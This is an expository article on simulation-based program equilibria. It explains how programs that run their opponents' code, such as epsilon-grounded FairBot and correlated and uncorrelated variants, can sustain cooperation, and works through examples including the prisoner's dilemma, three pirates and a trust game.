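# Which outcomes can simulating programs sustain? Simulation-based program equilibria

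## Program games and the two-player program that simulates its opponent

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the source code of the other players' programs as input and chooses an action for its player. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described the idea in the 1980s. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, arrived at it again by considering software agents that bid for people in internet auctions, and gave the field its name and central concept. Program games now also model AI agents that can read one another's code.

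When programs can read each other's code, a player can make a conditional promise, such as "my program cooperates if yours does." A program can check the condition by comparing texts, searching for a proof about the other program, or running the other program to see what it returns. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, asked which outcomes players can sustain if their programs check one another only by running them. If these programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain almost every outcome that any programs could, but they can sustain fewer if each has only its own source.

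### Cooperation between exact copies

In a prisoner's dilemma with small sums of money, two strangers each choose between taking 1 for themselves ("defecting") and giving the other player 3 ("cooperating"). If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player gets exactly 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in the ordinary one-shot game both defect, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation.

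The players now submit programs. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one. It is an ordinary Nash equilibrium with programs in place of actions. Programs may draw random numbers, in which case the payoffs are averages. They also have to halt, since a program that runs forever never returns an action. Tennenholtz ensured halting by using a programming language without loops. Cooper and colleagues instead require that the submitted programs halt against each other with probability 1, and much of the analysis depends on this condition.

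Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma, which later authors call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. So mutual cooperation is stable even though the players play the game only once.

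The same trick works far beyond the prisoner's dilemma, but we need three definitions to say how far. A player's *minimax payoff* is the most the player can secure when all the others act to hold that payoff down. Formally, for player i, it is the minimum, over the others' strategies, of the maximum, over i's own actions, of i's expected payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above it is 1, because the worst the other player can do is refuse to give, and the best reply is to take. Payoffs are *individually rational* if every player gets at least the minimax payoff, and strictly so if every player gets more. Payoffs are *feasible* if the players can obtain them on average from some choice of strategies.

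Feasibility can be defined with or without letting the players coordinate their randomness. Suppose two friends are choosing between two concerts. They get 2 and 1 if both go to the first, 1 and 2 if both go to the second, and nothing if they go to different ones. If they toss a shared coin to choose, they can average 1.5 each. If each tosses a coin privately, they sometimes go to different concerts, and no pair of independent strategies gives both of them 1.5, so those payoffs are feasible only with correlation.

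Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible, individually rational ones, where feasible means achievable without correlation. Game theorists call such a result a folk theorem, after older results about repeated games. The proof uses a longer version of the copy check. Everyone submits the same program, which contains each player's agreed strategy and, as a punishment for each player, the strategies the others use to hold that player to the minimax payoff. The programs play the agreed strategies if all the texts match, but if player i's text differs, the other programs carry out the punishment for i.

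The theorem allows many outcomes, including lopsided ones. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, Caspar Oesterheld gave Filan an example in which one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always does. In the game above, the first player then averages 3.4 and the second 1.8. Both averages exceed 1, so the arrangement is stable. The second player would accept it even if the first cooperated only a third of the time, but below that the second would do better with a program that always defects.

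The copy check is fragile because it compares the programs' text. If one player's program has an extra space, the texts differ, both programs defect, and each player gets 1 even though both meant to cooperate. The same happens if one player writes the rule in a different order, as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Howard noticed this problem in 1988, as van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) note in *Program equilibrium*. Players who can talk beforehand may agree on one file, but players who write their programs separately will hardly ever produce identical text. Testing whether the two programs behave alike, whatever their text, would avoid the problem, but no algorithm can decide that for programs in general.

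Proof-based programs offer a way round this. The program in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) cooperates if there is a proof that the opponent's program cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate with each other, by a result in logic, Löb's theorem. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked the version with a limit on proof length using the proof checker Lean 4. But if the opponent's program is a large neural network, its behaviour depends on an enormous number of numerical weights that contain no readable rules, so proving anything about what it returns may be impossible in practice.

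### Running the opponent

It is hard to prove things about a neural network but easy to run one. So the natural program runs the opponent's program, with its own code as the input, and copies the result. It gives against an opponent that always gives and takes against one that always takes.

A program that starts by simulating its opponent never returns when it plays against a copy of itself. Player 1's program runs player 2's program, which starts by running player 1's program, and so on without end, so no call ever gets the result it needs to finish.

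Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, which the journal printed in 2019, mended this with one extra line. The program ϵGroundedFairBot does the following:

1. With a small probability ϵ, cooperate at once, without running anything.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on this program and return whatever action it returns.

When two of these programs meet, each call in the chain stops with probability ϵ. Eventually one call stops and returns "cooperate", and each call above it copies that result, so the programs cooperate with certainty even if ϵ is tiny. The probability of exactly k simulations is (1−ϵ)ᵏϵ, and the average number is (1−ϵ)/ϵ, which is 19 when ϵ = 0.05. At that value, about one run in 170 needs a hundred simulations or more.

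Filan objected that most of this computation is unproductive back-and-forth, and that the amount grows as ϵ shrinks, whereas the work of finding a proof does not depend on ϵ. Oesterheld largely agreed and suggested a compiler that recognises the pattern, samples the depth of the chain directly from its distribution and skips the calls.

Is the pair an equilibrium? Suppose player 2 submits ϵGroundedFairBot, and player 1 switches to some program that defects against it with probability q. Each defection is worth 1 to player 1, so the gain is q on average. Player 2's program cooperates blindly with probability ϵ. With probability 1−ϵ it runs player 1's program, on the same input that program has in the real game, and so it finds a defection with probability q and copies it. Each copied defection costs player 1 the gift of 3. The net change for player 1 is

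q − 3(1−ϵ)q = (3ϵ − 2)q,

which is zero or negative as long as ϵ is at most 2/3. Cooperation therefore survives a surprisingly large ϵ, and at ϵ = 1/2 the average number of simulations is down to one. The players need not agree on the value either. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, states the result for two different values between 0 and 2/3, only one of which has to be above zero, since the chain passes through both programs in turn and either one can end it.

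A large ϵ, however, makes ϵGroundedFairBot easier to exploit. Against a program that always takes, it gives 3 away with probability ϵ. Its player then averages 1−ϵ and the opponent 1+3ϵ, or 0.95 and 1.15 at ϵ = 0.05. At ϵ = 2/3 the opponent averages 3, the same as it would get by cooperating, so this calculation gives the same threshold.

ϵGroundedFairBot responds only to what the other program returns, so spaces and the order of clauses in that program's code no longer matter. It even cooperates with programs built on a different principle, such as one that searches for a proof of "if this program cooperates, the opponent cooperates". Against ϵGroundedFairBot the proof is immediate, because ϵGroundedFairBot either cooperates under the ϵ clause or copies what the other program returns. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that the main proof-based programs and ϵGroundedFairBot all cooperate with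 one another in the prisoner's dilemma, with a minor adjustment to one of them. CliqueBot is the exception, since it defects against everything except itself.

ϵGroundedFairBot also cooperates with a program that gives unconditionally, so its player gets 3 when taking would have earned 4. Filan finds this sad. Oesterheld is less sure, at least when a strategic opponent wrote the program. The opponent may have chosen at random among several programs, including an apparently naive one and others that check how the naive one is treated. Avoiding this cooperation would also be awkward, because testing whether the opponent would punish a defection requires running the opponent against more than one program, so every call would make two further calls. The same doubling causes trouble with three players.

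### From tit for tat to ϵGroundedπBot

ϵGroundedFairBot closely resembles tit for tat, the well-known strategy for playing the prisoner's dilemma many times over: cooperate in the first round, then copy the opponent's last move. The call at the bottom of the chain corresponds to the first round, when there is nothing yet to respond to. Each call above it corresponds to a later round.

Oesterheld generalized this approach to other two-player games. With probability ϵ, an ϵGroundedπBot immediately plays a fixed opening strategy. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and applies a rule π to the resulting action. For tit for tat, π is "return the same action". Another π might be slightly more generous than the action it receives, to draw an opponent gradually into cooperation. π can be any strategy for the repeated game that depends only on the opponent's last move, and the program inherits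 that strategy's properties. For example, tit for tat loses a little to a constant defector only in the first round, and ϵGroundedFairBot similarly loses a little to one only with probability ϵ.

The restriction to a single move rules out win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected, because π never receives the program's own last move. It also rules out many of the stable outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem, even with two players. In the 60% deal, for example, player 2 agrees to cooperate always and player 1 agrees to cooperate six times out of ten. Player 2's program draws one action of player 1's and has to cooperate even if that action is a defection, since the agreement allows player 1 to defect four times in ten. Player 1 can therefore defect every time without losing player 2's cooperation, and gets 4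 instead of 3.4. CliqueBot-style programs avoid this problem because they compare texts and do not have to judge a probability from one draw.

### Two failures with three players

Cooper and colleagues show that the obvious extension to three players, in which each program runs both of its opponents with probability 1−ϵ, can fail to halt.

A program that runs two others makes 2(1−ϵ) direct simulations on average. These make 4(1−ϵ)² between them, then 8(1−ϵ)³, and so on. For ϵ below one half the numbers grow at every level. Let h be the probability that a call eventually halts. It halts if the ϵ clause applies, or if it does not apply and both of the calls below halt, so

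h = ϵ + (1−ϵ)h².

The solutions are h = 1 and h = ϵ/(1−ϵ). For ϵ below one half, the smaller one is correct, because the chance of halting within a given depth rises towards it without ever passing it. At ϵ = 0.1, that chance is 0.1 at depth zero, 0.109 within one level and about 0.1107 within two, and its limit is 1/9. The programs therefore run forever eight times out of nine and produce no outcome, whereas in the two-player chain a small ϵ only made them take longer to halt.

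More generally, the chance of halting falls below 1 as soon as a call makes more than one simulation on average. One way to live with this is to run a single opponent, picked at random, and in some games that is enough. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including itself, and each defector keeps 2 instead. Let every program copy one randomly chosen opponent. If player 1 defects with probability q, each of the other two defects with some probability p, either from running player 1's program or from running the program of the other innocent player:

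p = ((1−ϵ)/2)q + ((1−ϵ)/2)p, which gives p = ((1−ϵ)/(1+ϵ))q.

Player 1 gains q and loses 2p by defecting, which is not profitable for ϵ up to 1/3. The programs don't have to work out who defected first, because the punishment is defection, which hurts every player, including the first defector.

Cooper and colleagues' Example 1 takes that convenience away. Players 2 and 3 each either cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can cooperate, which changes no payoff, or move 3 units from player 2 to player 3 (the action P₂), or move 3 units from player 3 to player 2 (P₃). The payoffs, in the order of players 1, 2 and 3, are:

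| Players 2 and 3 | Player 1 cooperates | Player 1 plays P₂ | Player 1 plays P₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 3, 9 | 6, 9, 3 |
| only 2 defects | 3, 11, 3 | 3, 8, 6 | 3, 14, 0 |
| only 3 defects | 3, 3, 11 | 3, 0, 14 | 3, 6, 8 |
| both defect | 0, 8, 8 | 0, 5, 11 | 0, 11, 5 |

For all three players to cooperate in equilibrium, player 2 must not gain by defecting. Defecting raises player 2's payoff from 3 to 8. Player 1 can take back 3 of that gain by playing P₂, and player 3 can take back another 3 by defecting in return. Only both punishments together cancel the gain of 5, so player 3's program has to answer a defection with a defection. Such replies make a simulated defection ambiguous. If player 1's program runs player 2's program and gets a defection, player 2 may have defected first, or player 2's program may have run player 3's, found a defection and answered it.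 In the second case, P₂ takes 3 from player 2, who is innocent, and gives it to player 3, who defected first.

For example, suppose ϵ is negligible and player 1's program tosses a coin to decide whom to simulate, then punishes that player if it finds them defecting. If player 2 defects, player 3's program detects this and defects too, so player 1's program finds a defection whichever player it simulates. It is equally likely to punish player 2, which lowers player 2's payoff by 3, or player 3, which raises player 2's payoff by 3, so its average effect on player 2 is zero. Player 2 gains 5 from defecting and loses 3 to player 3's response, for an expected net gain of 2.

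Weighting the coin does not help. Let a be the probability that player 1's program runs player 2's, b the probability that it runs player 3's, and r the probability that player 3's program runs player 2's. If player 2 defects, the punishment lowers player 2's payoff by 3a − 3br + 3r on average. For this to reach 5 with r below 1, a has to exceed b by more than 2/3. By the same calculation for a defection by player 3, b has to exceed a by more than 2/3. Having player 1's program punish the player whose program it did *not* run fails for the same reason, and having it always punish the same player leaves the other free to defect.

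The players also can't simply raise ϵ until two simulations per call become safe, because that takes ϵ = 1/2. Each program would then act without simulating half the time, and the expected punishment would drop from 6 to at most 3, which is less than the gain of 5. To tell a first defection from a reply to one, player 1's program needs the actions of both other players at successive steps, so it must run several simulations in a single run. Cooper and colleagues allow this by having each program limit in advance how deep the simulations beneath it can go.

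## Three or more players with shared random numbers

Cooper and colleagues treat every program as deterministic and give it an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input, whereas most programming languages let a program request random numbers as it needs them. Given the same list, the program always returns the same action. A program that simulates another must also supply that program's list, and by choosing the list it can control how long the simulation runs.

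Each program receives two such lists, a *shared sequence* that is the same for every program and a *private sequence* of its own.

### Time steps

Cooper and colleagues call their new program a correlated ϵGroundedπBot. It does the following:

1. Read the shared sequence up to the first number below ϵ, and let T be the count of numbers before it.
2. If T is zero, run nothing and play the opening move of the policy π.
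3. Otherwise, run every player's program, its own included, on the shared sequence with the first number removed, then with the first two removed, and so on up to the first T.
4. Apply π to all the actions that these runs return, in order, and play the result.

Suppose there are three players, ϵ is 0.1 and the shared sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. The first number below 0.1 is the fourth, so T is 3. With all three numbers before it removed, the sequence starts at 0.04, and a program that receives it acts at once. Cooper and colleagues call this time step 1. Each extra number at the front puts a program one step later:

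| Shared sequence the program receives | Time step | Programs it runs directly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04, … | 1 | none |
| 0.81, 0.04, … | 2 | all three on step 1 |
| 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, … | 3 | all three on steps 1 and 2 |
| 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, … | 4 | all three on steps 1, 2 and 3 |

The real programs are on step 4, and only their actions earn payoffs. The first three steps are hypothetical. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld describes each one as a prediction of what the players would have done if that step had been the real one.

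A program on step 2 cannot determine whether it is in a simulation, because a real game could equally have begun with 0.81, 0.04. It can determine only that two steps, including its own, have led up to its action. Similarly, players of a repeated game that ends with probability ϵ after each round know how many rounds they have played, but not whether the current one is the last.

Because the program now has the whole history, π can be any strategy for a repeated game. It can be win-stay, lose-shift, since the program runs itself and so has its own last move. It can also be "grim trigger", which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever. The history also resolves the ambiguity in the three-player game where player 1 has to punish whoever defected first. If player 2 defects on step 2 and player 3 responds on step 3, player 1's program has both actions in order and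 plays P₂.

### Halting and running time

Duclaux and colleagues chose proof-based programs because naive mutual simulation can go on forever. Here, every call removes at least one number from the front of the shared sequence, so after at most T levels of simulation every program is on step 1 and stops. The failed three-player version of ϵGroundedFairBot drew fresh random numbers in each call, whereas with a shared sequence all branches of the tree end at the same number. A sequence that never falls below ϵ would cause an endless run, but its probability is zero.

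The players can choose different values of ϵ. If player 2 used 0.4 in the example, player 2's program would read only as far as 0.35 and run each program once, while the other two would still read as far as 0.04. No program reads past the first number below the smallest ϵ, and each call moves closer to that number, so every program still halts.

Cooper and colleagues prove that the other players' programs still halt if one player submits any of a wide range of different programs. Roughly, this outsider must not run itself against the actual opponents, must make finitely many calls to the submitted programs, must halt if those calls do, and must never remove more than some fixed number c of entries from the sequence it passes on. Without the limit c, the outsider might skip every number below ϵ. With it, the outsider eventually reaches c+1 consecutive numbers below ϵ and can't skip them all,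 so the programs it runs there act at once. The outsider may pass on the whole sequence, since the other programs will shorten it before they call the outsider again.

Running time is a bigger problem. In the three-player example, a program on step 2 makes 3 calls. A program on step 3 makes 6 calls directly, and three of those are to programs on step 2, which make 3 more each, for 15 in all. On step 4 the total is 63. Each additional step multiplies the number of calls by about four, but at ϵ = 0.1 it is only slightly less likely to be reached than the step before. The average number of calls is therefore infinite, even though every run ends. Cooper and colleagues show more generally that the number of calls at least doubles with each step, and that the average running time is infinite if at least two of the programs have an ϵ below one half.

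Most of the 63 calls are repeats. Only 9 are distinct, one for each of the three programs at each of the three steps. A deterministic program always returns the same action on the same input, so the computer can store each result and reuse it. With storage, n players with T earlier steps need at most n times T calls. At ϵ = 0.1, about one run in eight has at least 20 earlier steps. With exactly 20, three players would need over a trillion calls without storage and 60 with it. Averaged over all runs at this ϵ, three players need 27 calls with storage. If the time to compute π grows no faster than some power of the length of the history, the average running time with storage is finite and grows no faster than a power of 1/ϵ.

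### Hiding private random numbers

All of this assumes that the programs base their actions on the shared sequence. Suppose instead that player 2's program uses its private numbers to determine whether it defects. The programs of players 1 and 3 do not have those numbers, so each must use its own when it simulates player 2. One simulation might then result in defection and the other in cooperation, so only one of the two programs would punish.

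Cooper and colleagues prevent this by *screening* simulated actions. If a simulated program reads a private number, the simulation returns a marker with that player's name instead of the action. Passing the private sequence on to another simulation does not count as reading it. The rule is based on whether the program read the numbers because no algorithm can decide in general whether they made any difference. Everything a simulation returns therefore depends only on the shared sequence, so the real programs all have the same history.

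A policy can treat the marker as a defection and punish it. Filan doubted that players would agree on this, since a player might reasonably think that their private randomness doesn't concern anyone else. Oesterheld granted the point for games in which private randomness does no harm. As an example of harm, he described a thief who can steal any one of 20 resources and whom the others can stop only by guarding the right one. If the thief chooses privately, the others can't predict which to guard, so any private randomness is suspicious. Passwords are an awkward case, because everyone can work out a password drawn from the shared sequence. Oesterheld answered that the others' programs can punish anyone who uses such a password to break in.

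The punishers may need private randomness themselves, because they sometimes have to randomize to hold a player to the minimax payoff, and the punished player's program could predict any choice drawn from the shared sequence. When they draw privately, their simulated actions appear in the history as markers. These markers do no harm, because the first deviation came earlier and is still in the history.

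### From the repeated game to a folk theorem

Suppose all players use these programs with the same ϵ, except that one player may submit any program that halts against the others. Cooper and colleagues prove that each player's average payoff then equals ϵ times their average total payoff in the matching repeated game, which ends with probability ϵ after each round.

The factor ϵ appears because players receive a payoff for every round in the repeated game but only for the last round in the program game. Each round that the players reach is the last with probability ϵ, so the expected payoff from the last round is ϵ times the expected total. For example, with ϵ = 0.1 and a payoff of 10 per round, the repeated game lasts 10 rounds on average, so the expected payoff is 100 in the repeated game and 10 in the program game.

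The result applies to equilibria because it allows one outsider. Whatever its code, the outsider returns an action at each step, and these actions amount to a strategy for the repeated game. So if no player can gain by deviating in the repeated game, none can gain by submitting a different program in the program game.

This implies a folk theorem. If payoffs are feasible with correlation and strictly individually rational, some program equilibrium of correlated ϵGroundedπBots with a common and small enough ϵ achieves exactly those payoffs. In the three-player game with the punishments P₂ and P₃, the minimax payoffs are 0 for player 1 and 5 for each of the others. The programs can therefore sustain the cooperative outcome, which gives every player 6. Unlike Tennenholtz's theorem, this one excludes payoffs that give some player exactly their minimax payoff, but includes payoffs that need correlation.

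The proof adapts a standard argument about repeated games. Everyone follows a fixed sequence of actions, one combination for each time step, whose average payoffs are the agreed ones. If someone departs from it, all the others hold the first player who did so to the minimax payoff from then on. Suppose that at every point in the sequence each player can expect at least δ more per step than the minimax payoff. A deviator gains at most some fixed amount M once and then loses at least δ on each later step. There are (1−ϵ)/ϵ later steps on average, so deviating does not pay if

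δ(1−ϵ)/ϵ ≥ M,

which holds once ϵ is small enough. If the agreed payoff were equal to the minimax payoff, δ would be zero and the punishment would cost the deviator nothing. The punishment doesn't have to last forever, either. Cooper and colleagues note that it could stop once the deviator is worse off than before.

The two friends choosing between concerts can use such a sequence instead of a coin. Their programs go to the first concert on odd time steps and to the second on even ones. Both programs read the same time step, so the friends always go to the same concert. At ϵ = 0.1, the real step is odd about 53% of the time, which gives them average payoffs of 1.53 and 1.47. A slightly less regular sequence gives each friend exactly 1.5.

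Others had already used shared randomness to make simulations stop together. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Clifton studied players with private information, such as a country whose rival does not know the strength of its army. Their programs consult a common random device that gives the same answer to all calls at the same depth of nesting. They too proved a folk theorem, but their programs can read the probabilities with which the others randomize, whereas a correlated ϵGroundedπBot gets a single action from each run. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer gave the players one central device that simulates the whole interaction. The simulated players may also have access to this device. They showed that this game, too, is equivalent to a repeated one. Cooper and colleagues describe their own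 programs as, very roughly, a decentralised version of the device.

### The three pirates

In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates have plundered 30 gold pieces. Each can cooperate, defect by trying to run off with more than a fair share, or hire a lawyer to enforce a fair split. The main outcomes are:

| What the pirates do | Gold pieces |
|---|---|
| All three cooperate | 10 each |
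| One defects, the other two cooperate | 14 for the defector, 0 for the others |
| One defects, one hires a lawyer, one cooperates | 14 for the defector, 0 for the others |
| One hires a lawyer, the other two cooperate | 9 for the one who hires, 10 for the others |
| At least two hire a lawyer | 9 each, whatever the third does |

If at least two pirates defect and at most one hires a lawyer, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and the remaining pirate gets nothing. The defectors lose the rest of the gold in the sea. Hiring a lawyer doesn't help against a defector if no one else hires one, because the pirate who hired the lawyer ends up with no money to pay the lawyer.

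In the ordinary game, cooperation by all three is unstable because any pirate can get 14 by defecting. But two pirates can hold the third to 9 by both hiring lawyers. The minimax payoff is 9 for pirates 1 and 2, and 0 for pirate 3, who gets nothing if the other two defect. So 10 each is strictly individually rational, and by the folk theorem, some set of programs can sustain it.

Cooper and colleagues give the programs explicitly. Each pirate submits a correlated ϵGroundedπBot whose policy is to cooperate if every simulated action so far was to cooperate, and otherwise to hire a lawyer. A marker does not count as cooperation, so it also leads to hiring a lawyer. When all three pirates submit this program, they cooperate at every step and each gets 10.

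Now suppose that pirate 1 submits a different program. Let X be the first time step on which it does anything other than cooperate. The real step is T+1, so there are three cases:

- If X comes after the real step, everyone cooperates and pirate 1 gets 10.
- If X is the real step, the other two programs have found only cooperation and still cooperate. Pirate 1 gets at most 14, a gain of 4.
- If X comes before the real step, both of the other programs find the deviation and hire lawyers. Pirate 1 gets 9, a loss of 1.

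For example, pirate 1's program might cooperate on steps 1 and 2 and defect from step 3 on. With the sequence 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, the real step is 4, the other two programs detect the defection on step 3, and pirate 1 gets 9. Without the initial 0.62, the real step would have been 3 and pirate 1 would have got 14.

Pirate 1 would like to defect only on the real step, but the program cannot tell which step that is. Once the sequence is long enough to include a given step, that step is the real one with probability ϵ and an earlier, simulated one with probability 1−ϵ. So for every time that the first deviation falls on the real step, it falls before it (1−ϵ)/ϵ times on average. If P is the probability that it falls on the real step, pirate 1's average gain is at most

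4P − ((1−ϵ)/ϵ)P.

This is zero or negative when (1−ϵ)/ϵ is at least 4, which means ϵ is at most 1/5. A program that always defects gets 14 with probability ϵ and 9 otherwise, so it averages 9.5 at ϵ = 0.1, 10 at ϵ = 1/5 and 10.5 at ϵ = 0.3. Waiting until a later step to defect doesn't help, because the ratio is the same at every step.

Defecting at random doesn't help pirate 1 either. If pirate 1's program bases the choice on the shared sequence, the other two programs find the same defections on the same steps. If it uses private numbers, both find a marker. The two programs must hire their lawyers together, and in either case they do. They can't guarantee this when each program has only its own random numbers.

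## What fails when random numbers are private

Without a shared sequence, each program has only its own random numbers to pass to the programs it runs. Cooper and colleagues call their program for this setting an uncorrelated ϵGroundedπBot. It works almost exactly like the correlated version, but uses its own sequence instead of the shared one. It halts under essentially the same conditions, and its average running time is again finite if the computer stores results.

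When random numbers are private, the programs can simulate different histories. Pirate 2's program can't access pirate 1's random numbers, so it runs pirate 1's program on pirate 2's numbers. In that simulation, pirate 1 may defect, and pirates 2 and 3 may both hire lawyers in response. Pirate 3's program runs the same programs on different numbers and may find that everyone cooperates. In the real game, pirate 2 is then the only one to hire a lawyer, and a single lawyer does nothing against a defector. On AXRP, Oesterheld called such simulated histories "complete fiction". Public random numbers don't help either if the programs take them from different sources.

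When random numbers are private, whether a program detects a deviation is independent of whether the deviation really happens and of whether any other program detects it. Pirate 1 can exploit this with a program that finds the first number below ϵ in its sequence, looks at the number after it, and defects if that number is below 3/4. Shortening the sequence from the front leaves this number in place. Each of the other programs therefore finds pirate 1 defecting either on every simulated step or on none, so simulating more steps gives it no more information.

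Suppose ϵ is negligible and the other two pirates hire lawyers when they find a defection. Each does so three times out of four, but independently, so they both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 then gets 9. The rest of the time, pirate 1 defects three times out of four and gets 14, and otherwise cooperates and gets 10, for an average of 13. Pirate 1's overall average is 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still gets 14 from every defection and averages 10.66.

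Lawyers fail to deter pirate 1 from defecting with a probability below about 0.88, because the two lawyers coincide too rarely. Defecting in return fails when that probability is above about 0.69, because it hurts pirate 1 only when pirate 1 cooperates. Neither response deters pirate 1 from defecting with probability 3/4, and mixing them is never better than using the stronger one. So uncorrelated ϵGroundedπBots cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates.

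### The general condition

Cooper and colleagues extend this reasoning to all games. Let sᵢ be player i's agreed strategy and vᵢ the agreed payoff. Player i deviates by playing some other strategy sᵢ′ with probability q. Each other player j has a punishment Sⱼ′, which is a rule that assigns a response to each deviating action. Uncorrelated ϵGroundedπBots can sustain the agreement only if, for every player i, there are punishments such that for all q and sᵢ′

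vᵢ ≥ uᵢ( (1−q)sᵢ + q sᵢ′ , (1−q)sⱼ + q Sⱼ′(sᵢ′) for every j ≠ i ).

Here uᵢ is player i's average payoff when all players draw their actions independently. Player i deviates with probability q, and each other player independently punishes with probability q. With two punishers, both punish with probability q², but both punish during a real deviation with probability only q³.

This condition is necessary because a deviator can always use the trick with the number after the first one below ϵ, which limits the probability of detection to q. It is also almost sufficient. Some set of these programs sustains the agreed payoffs if they are feasible without correlation and the inequality still holds after adding λq to the right-hand side, for some positive λ. The λq term allows for cases in which a program acts without simulating, and for some error in how the programs carry out mixed strategies.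 Cooper and colleagues print this term with a minus sign, but their proof needs a plus, since a minus would make the condition easier to meet than the necessary one.

A simpler test works when q is very small, because two players then hardly ever depart from the agreement at the same time, and the effects of their departures add up. These programs can't sustain the agreement if player i's gain from deviating while the others keep to it exceeds the sum of the largest losses that the other players could each inflict on player i by departing alone.

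### A trust game

Two players are enough for this test to exclude a sensible outcome. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to player 2. Money sent doubles to 6. Player 2 can be fair and return 4, or be greedy and keep everything. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

| | Player 2 is fair | Player 2 is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
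| Player 1 sends | 4, 2 | 0, 6 |

The minimax payoffs are 3 and 0, so both players do strictly better if player 1 sends and player 2 is fair. Tennenholtz's programs can sustain this outcome, but uncorrelated ϵGroundedπBots can't, because player 2 gains an extra 4 by being greedy. The harshest punishment player 1 can impose alone is to keep the money, which lowers player 2's payoff by only 2.

To see what goes wrong, suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money if the result is fair. If player 2 is greedy with probability q, player 1 sends with probability 1−q. Player 2 then averages 2+4q whenever the money arrives, because the simulation has no bearing on what player 2 really does. Player 2's overall average is

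(1−q)(2+4q),

which is 2.25 at q = 1/4. Any q below 1/2 beats being fair.

A second simulation solves the problem. Player 1's program can split its random numbers into odd and even entries, run player 2's program once on each set, and send the money only if both runs return "fair". Player 2 then averages

(1−q)²(2+4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³,

which is never above 2. Player 2 simply submits a program that is always fair. Player 1 has no reason to deviate, since keeping the money yields 3 instead of 4, so player 2's program doesn't need to simulate anything and the two runs can't set off an endless tree of calls. Oesterheld pointed out on AXRP that if only one player needs to simulate, that player's program could run 10,000 simulations. An ϵGroundedπBot can't do this, because running several simulating programs on fresh random numbers brings back the halting problem.

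Uncorrelated ϵGroundedπBots do have an advantage over the original ϵGroundedπBot, even with two players. Suppose that a greedy player 2 takes only 4 and sends 2 back, and that the players agree on greed half the time, for about 3 each. Player 2's program is fair on odd steps and greedy on even ones. Player 1's program sends the money unless the last simulated step was odd and player 2 was greedy on it. If player 2 is also greedy on a fraction x of the odd steps, player 1 keeps the money with probability x/2. For tiny ϵ, player 2 averages

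(1−x/2)(3+x) = 3 − x/2 − x²/2,

which is less than 3. The original program receives a single action without a step number, so it can't distinguish excessive greed from the agreed amount.

### Programs that only simulate

The trust game suggests that a cleverer simulating program might also work for the pirates. To rule this out, Cooper and colleagues define a broad class of "simulationist" programs. A simulationist program uses the other programs only by running them, on inputs that are either the submitted programs or simulationist programs. A program that always defects is simulationist, and so is every ϵGroundedπBot. CliqueBot is not, because it compares the programs' texts.

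The definition refers to itself to close a loophole. Suppose player 1's program could run player 2's program against any opponent, and used one that cooperates only with programs whose text contains a certain word. If player 2 submitted ϵGroundedFairBot, it would usually run this opponent with its own code as the input and copy the result. The output would then reveal something about player 2's text, even though player 1's program never read it. With three players, two programs could use the same method to check whether the third player's program matches a given text exactly.

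A further condition is that the programs must still halt if one player switches to a program that halts on every input on which the old one did. This excludes programs designed to run forever when they find a wrong action. The definition of program equilibrium considers only deviations after which every program halts, so such a program would remove a deviation from consideration instead of making it unprofitable.

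Every simulationist program implicitly has a time step, determined by how deeply its calls nest when it runs against the other submitted programs. A program that makes no calls is on step 1, a program that makes calls that make no further calls is on step 2, and so on. The step depends on the program's own random numbers, so the players' steps are independent when those numbers are private.

Suppose player i submits a program that first runs player i's original program to determine its step. If the step is before t, it returns the original's action. From step t on, it plays something else. A program on step t or earlier can't detect this, because it only makes calls on steps before its own, where the new program still acts like the original. Only programs on step t+1 or later can detect the deviation.

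The resulting theorem gives a necessary condition for equilibrium. There must be a distribution of time steps for each player under which no deviation of this kind benefits the deviator, even if every player on a later step learns the deviator's exact new strategy. The theorem therefore covers programs that run any number of simulations.

### Why the pirates can't cooperate

Suppose simulationist programs did sustain full cooperation among the pirates. Let pirate 1 defect from some step on, and let a be the probability that pirate 1's program is on that step or a later one. Assume a is at least 3/4.

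If the others respond by defecting, pirate 1 still gets 14 with probability a, which averages at least 10.5. They have to respond with lawyers. Let b be the probability that pirate 2's program is on a late enough step to find the defection, and suppose, to make deterrence as easy as possible, that pirate 3's program always finds it. Pirate 1 gets 9 with probability b and otherwise averages 10+4a. Deterrence requires

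9b + (1−b)(10+4a) ≤ 10, which gives b ≥ 4a/(4a+1).

When a is at least 3/4, the bound on b is also at least 3/4. Pirate 2's program must therefore be at least one step further on with probability at least 3/4.

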